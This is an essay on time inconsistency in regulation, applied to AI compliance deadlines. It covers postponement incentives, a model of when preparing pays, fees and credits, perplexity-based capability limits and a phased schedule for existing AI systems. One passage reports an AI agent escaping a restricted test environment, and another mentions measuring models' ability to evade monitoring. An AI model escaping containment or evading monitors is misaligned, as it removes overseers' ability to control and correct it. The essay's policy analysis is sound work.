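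The best policy to announce today may not be the best one to carry out later, a problem economists call time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People expect this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the defences.

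Once people have made the decisions the government wanted to influence, it has one less reason to be strict, even though the government in this example is neither corrupt nor short-sighted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two economists won the Nobel prize, explains that the problem comes from this order of events.

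Suppose 100 companies sell AI hiring tools, and a government must decide whether to enforce a deadline or postpone it for a year. Postponement harms applicants by €100,000 for each tool that isn't ready. Enforcement takes those tools off the market. If 20 tools are unready, their customers can switch to the other 80 at a cost of €50,000 per unready tool. Enforcement then costs €1 million and postponement €2 million, so the government enforces the deadline. If 80 are unready, the remaining 20 can't serve everyone, and the cost of enforcement rises to €300,000 per unready tool. Enforcement then costs €24 million and postponement €8 million, so the government postpones.

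Companies' expectations about a deadline can be self-fulfilling. Companies that expect it to hold will prepare, which makes it easy to enforce, while those that expect a postponement will wait, which leads the regulator to postpone. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1998) shows that a company may even refuse to invest in order to force the regulator to drop a rule. A few large developers might be able to do this, though one small provider couldn't do it alone.

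Companies that do invest face the opposite danger. A government can set a high carbon tax to persuade companies to buy clean technology, then cut the tax once they have bought it, because voters like cheap energy. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) points out that companies foresee this too and hold back. Similarly, an AI provider might build an expensive human oversight system, and legislators might then relax the rule and let a competitor undercut the provider.

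Still, a deadline that nobody could move would be a mistake. *Credible commitment in carbon policy* (Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski, 2012) lists new knowledge about costs and damage as one source of regulatory uncertainty, alongside political change and bargaining between governments and companies. Legislators who learn that a required test doesn't work should be able to drop it, and with AI they may learn this often.

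### When does it pay to prepare?

Suppose the company behind the CV-ranking tool must meet a new standard in two years. Preparing now costs 10, in units of €10,000. If the company waits and the deadline slips, it pays nothing for the time being. If it waits and the deadline holds, it pays 24, because it has to hire consultants at short notice and stop selling the tool while they work. If p is the chance that the deadline holds, waiting costs 24p on average, and preparing pays if:

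10 < 24p, which means p > 10/24, or about 42%

Each extension lowers the company's estimate of p, the chance that the deadline will hold. Suppose the company starts with an estimate of two in three, as if it had seen two of three similar deadlines hold. Each postponement then counts as one more deadline that slipped.

| Postponements so far | Estimated chance that the next deadline holds | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
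|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 3 (67%) | 16 | Prepare |
| One | 2 in 4 (50%) | 12 | Prepare |
| Two | 2 in 5 (40%) | 9.6 | Wait |

Real companies won't count this mechanically. A postponement caused by missing standards should hurt the next deadline's credibility less once the standards exist. But a company that started out more sceptical than this one might stop preparing after a single extension.

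Legislators can also lower the threshold by rewarding early compliance. If a company that prepares now gets a grant of 2, its cost falls to 8 and the threshold to 8/24, or 33%. A reward of 2 that has value only if the rule takes effect, such as fewer inspections, lowers the threshold only to 10/26, or 38%.

Another way is to charge companies for being late. Suppose any provider that misses the original date owes a fee of 1 in the first quarter, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and 4 in the fourth, even if legislators give it more time to comply. Waiting then costs something when the deadline slips. If the fees during the extension add up to F, preparing pays if:

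p > (10 − F) / (24 − F)

A six-month extension costs a late company 3, which lowers the threshold to 7/21, or 33%. A one-year extension costs it 10, the same as preparing, so waiting no longer saves money, however likely postponement is.

A refund for prepared companies would have the same effect on the threshold. If the government promised to pay them 3 whenever it postponed the rule, companies would again prepare at anything above 33%. The refund would also make postponement expensive for the government. *Time-Consistent Carbon Pricing* (Chiappinelli and Neuhoff, 2020) analyses a similar device, in which a government commits itself by guaranteeing investors a fixed carbon price by contract.

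A moderate penalty can work better than a severe one if companies are more likely to believe it will be enforced. Being forced off the market would cost a late company 24, but if the company sees only a 30% chance of that, its expected cost is 7.2 and it waits. If it sees an 80% chance of being charged a fee of 15, its expected cost is 12 and it prepares.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Where governments have used it | Main weakness |
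|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The GDPR, which applied from its original date in 2018 | The date may arrive before standards or authorities are ready |
| Date tied to readiness | The EU's Entry/Exit System for border checks | A few slow participants can delay everyone |
| Interim milestones | The yearly steps in the American Tier 2 car limits | Companies may leave the hardest work until last |
| Fees for lateness | American penalties for truck engines over the emission limits | A low fee becomes a cheap licence to break the rule |
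| Tradable credits | Lead in American petrol, 1982 to 1987 | They suit only harms that regulators can measure and add together |
| End dates for exemptions | EU limits on hazardous substances in electronics | Officials can let an exemption run on |
| Extensions only for companies that show progress | Automatic brakes on American trains | The regulator must check the progress and be willing to refuse |

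A deadline that depends on readiness lets those who are not ready delay it for everyone. The EU planned to start recording travellers' fingerprints and faces at its borders in 2022, once member countries had declared their systems ready. Germany, France and the Netherlands were still not ready in 2024, and the system began only in October 2025. A fixed date avoids this problem but can produce a crisis that leads to an extension. Legislators could set a fixed date for duties that need no new standard, such as reporting incidents, and tie only the other duties to readiness.

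The US penalties for heavy engines show how hard it is to set a fee. Under the Clean Air Act, manufacturers whose engines miss a new limit can sometimes keep selling them by paying a penalty on each one. The penalty has to rise over time and remove any advantage over companies that complied. In January 2012, the EPA let Navistar pay up to $1,919 for each engine that emitted too much nitrogen oxide. Competitors that had already paid for cleaner engines sued, and a court struck down the arrangement that June because the EPA had skipped public comment. The EPA's final version raised the maximum to $3,775.

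Credits can discourage companies from jointly refusing to invest. Gersbach and Glazer find that tradable permits can solve this problem where an emissions tax alone may not, even if nobody trades. Intuitively, a company that refuses to invest then has to buy permits from competitors that did invest, instead of bargaining with the government. American refineries traded rights to use lead while the EPA cut the amount allowed in petrol. An AI provider could earn extra time on a later documentation duty by finishing its bias tests early, though it can't offset a biased hiring tool with a fair one.

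Fees and credits are secure only as long as the law behind them stays in place. In July 2025, Congress cut the fine for missing American fuel-economy standards to zero, which removed carmakers' main reason to buy credits from competitors that had beaten the standards.

An end date is less credible if exemptions can continue past it while officials consider renewal. The EU restricts lead and other hazardous substances in electronics but grants exemptions for up to five years in most cases. If a company applies for renewal in time, the exemption stays in force until the European Commission decides. Several exemptions that were due to end in July 2021 were still in force four years later. An end date for exempt AI systems should therefore take effect unless officials decide to extend it.

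Legislators could also let an independent authority decide on extensions, as many governments let central banks set interest rates. Perino discusses the objection that a government that can't commit to a policy may be equally unable to commit to leaving the authority alone. The objection is fair, but taking powers away from an authority is more conspicuous than moving a date in a long amending law, so legislators may be more reluctant to do it.

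### Companies that defend the rule

In his book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied why some reforms last. His cases include taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading, according to Brown University. Most of the reforms did not survive intact. Kelman's review of the book, *How to sustain reforms* (2008), notes that politicians often left a reform formally in place but weakened it with later policies.

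Airline deregulation did last. It abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system, and drove the airlines that had gained most from regulation into bankruptcy. New airlines entered the market and invested in routes that suited the new rules. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that policies tend to last when they encourage companies to make hard-to-reverse investments that depend on the policy continuing.

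Companies that comply early with an AI rule could defend it for the same reason, as California's truckers did in court. Firms that sell testing and auditing services could also lose business if the rule were dropped.

AI providers may defend a safety rule less reliably than airlines, though, because they can switch off many safeguards and save the running costs. Suppose compliance costs 10 at first and 1 a year afterwards. A provider that complies early wants the rule to stay while its competitors still have to spend the 10. Once everyone has complied, repeal would save every provider 1 a year. Industry support for the rule might therefore be strongest partway through a phase-in, which is a good reason to have some companies comply well before the final deadline.

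Patashnik and Zelizer warn in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that scholars have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies can be. They wrote about President Obama's health and banking laws, which opponents kept fighting after Congress passed them. Fewer beneficiaries would know about a rule for AI systems already in use, since most rejected job applicants never learn which tool ranked them.

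### Do strict future duties increase safety work now?

Future deadlines can prompt companies to invest before the rules take effect, as the American patents on emission controls suggest. A provider that expects a bias test in two years has a reason to look for bias now, when it is cheaper to fix.

But a future duty can also change what companies spend their safety budgets on. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules quickly become outdated and can encourage box-ticking. It recommends that regulators of the most advanced AI start with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them and add more detailed rules over time. A company can't prepare for a deadline, though, if it doesn't know what will satisfy the regulator. The paper assumes that the largest developers can cope with this uncertainty. A ten-person company selling hiring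 software probably can't, so it needs a specific test earlier.

A compromise is to let companies write safety cases, in which they choose how to argue, with structure and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already do this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) favours the approach but acknowledges that critics think it gives false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence of how well it works. A company could spend a great deal on a persuasive document without improving its system.

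Companies may also hold back improvements so that regulators don't make them compulsory. Suppose a provider finds a way to reduce the gap in shortlisting rates between two groups from 8 percentage points to 3. If the regulator makes 3 points the next standard, the provider has created a harder target for itself. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Regulators can reduce it by publishing several years of targets in advance, or by giving the company that sets a new best result more time to meet the next standard.

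Fixed compliance costs favor large companies. If preparing costs €100,000, a provider with 1,000 customers can recover it by charging each €100, while one with 20 customers must charge each €5,000. Regulators could narrow the difference by providing free tests and standard forms. Exempting small providers altogether would be harder to justify, because an applicant unfairly rejected by a small company's tool loses just as much as one rejected by a large company's.

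There is too little public data to show whether the EU's postponement changed what AI companies spend on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power and how well they oversee their AI agents. If developers did this regularly, researchers could compare spending before and after a deadline moved.

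We have better evidence about what companies do without a legal deadline. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Yet Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Developers will therefore sometimes delay their own work out of caution, but both companies now want shared rules, partly so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

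### Limits that depend on capability instead of a date

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Such a duty would start when a model reached a certain ability, whatever the date, so legislators would not have to guess years ahead when a danger will arise.

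OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers can measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of an AI speed limit on behalf of Anthropic but objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives feedback. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5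 before the more capable o3.

This weakness would matter even more for models already in use. Pretraining ends before a company releases a model, so the model's perplexity score stays the same however much reinforcement learning the company adds later. A regulator who relied on the score could treat a greatly improved model as unchanged.

Kaplan also argues that developers could worsen the score at almost no cost without weakening the model, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to cause unintended behaviour. The proposed remedy is to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures track the dangers more directly, but developers would have to agree on three tests instead of one.

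An imperfect limit could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best open-weight models. If the same were true of the leading developers' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would be, especially if a cap led companies to put more effort into other methods.

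Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but point out that developers would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. A developer that broke the limit could then catch up very quickly. This is another case of time inconsistency, because the longer the limit holds, the more a developer gains by breaking it. Larsen and colleagues want an independent third party to judge compliance and would prefer to limit the new methods too. OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it, so developers can't yet judge whether the limit will hold.

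### A phased duty for existing AI

A law for existing AI systems could combine several of these tools. The schedule below counts from the day the law is adopted and applies to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and medical devices, and to general-purpose models with dangerous abilities. Providers of lower-risk systems, such as software that drafts job advertisements, would only have to report serious incidents.

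| Who can still change the system | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted system | Register it and start reporting incidents | Test it and add outer safeguards | 24 months: meet the standard or withdraw it |
| Maker of a product with AI inside | Register each product and its AI version | Test a sample and warn users of any flaws | 48 months: update it or restrict its use |
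| Developer of an open-weight model | Publish known flaws | Publish test results and a corrected version if possible | None for copies it doesn't control |
| Business that runs an open-weight model | List the models it uses | Test its own versions | 24 months: meet the standard or switch model |

Risk tiers would give providers a reason to describe their products as low-risk. A general-purpose chatbot can rank job applicants even if nobody sells it for that. The law could place the hiring duties on any employer that used the chatbot this way, but the authority would first have to find out which employers did.

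Tiering duties by control could encourage companies to release models openly to avoid upgrading them, because open-weight developers would have lighter duties. The final exemption should therefore cover only copies that people downloaded before legislators proposed the law. A developer that released a new model after that would have to meet the standard first. Supporters of open models would reasonably object that this favours companies that keep their models to themselves.

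With no permanent exemption, every high-risk system that stayed in commercial use would eventually have to meet the standard. Providers without training records could submit test results instead. A small provider might still close a useful product because upgrading it would cost more than it would earn.

A provider that missed the deadline for a step would owe a fee that rose every quarter. Critics could fairly object that this lets providers pay to treat people unfairly. Paying the fee should therefore never allow a provider to delay repairing a dangerous defect. An authority could order the provider to fix such a defect at once, as aviation regulators do.

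A provider could get an extension of up to twelve months for the final step if it had registered its system, tested it and published a plan for the remaining work. It would still owe the fees unless the government caused the delay, for example by issuing a standard late. Large companies have more staff to write convincing plans, so they might get most of the extensions. The authority would also need enough experts to check the plans. If a few dozen staff had to review thousands of applications, they would probably approve nearly all of them, and providers would plan for the later date from the start.
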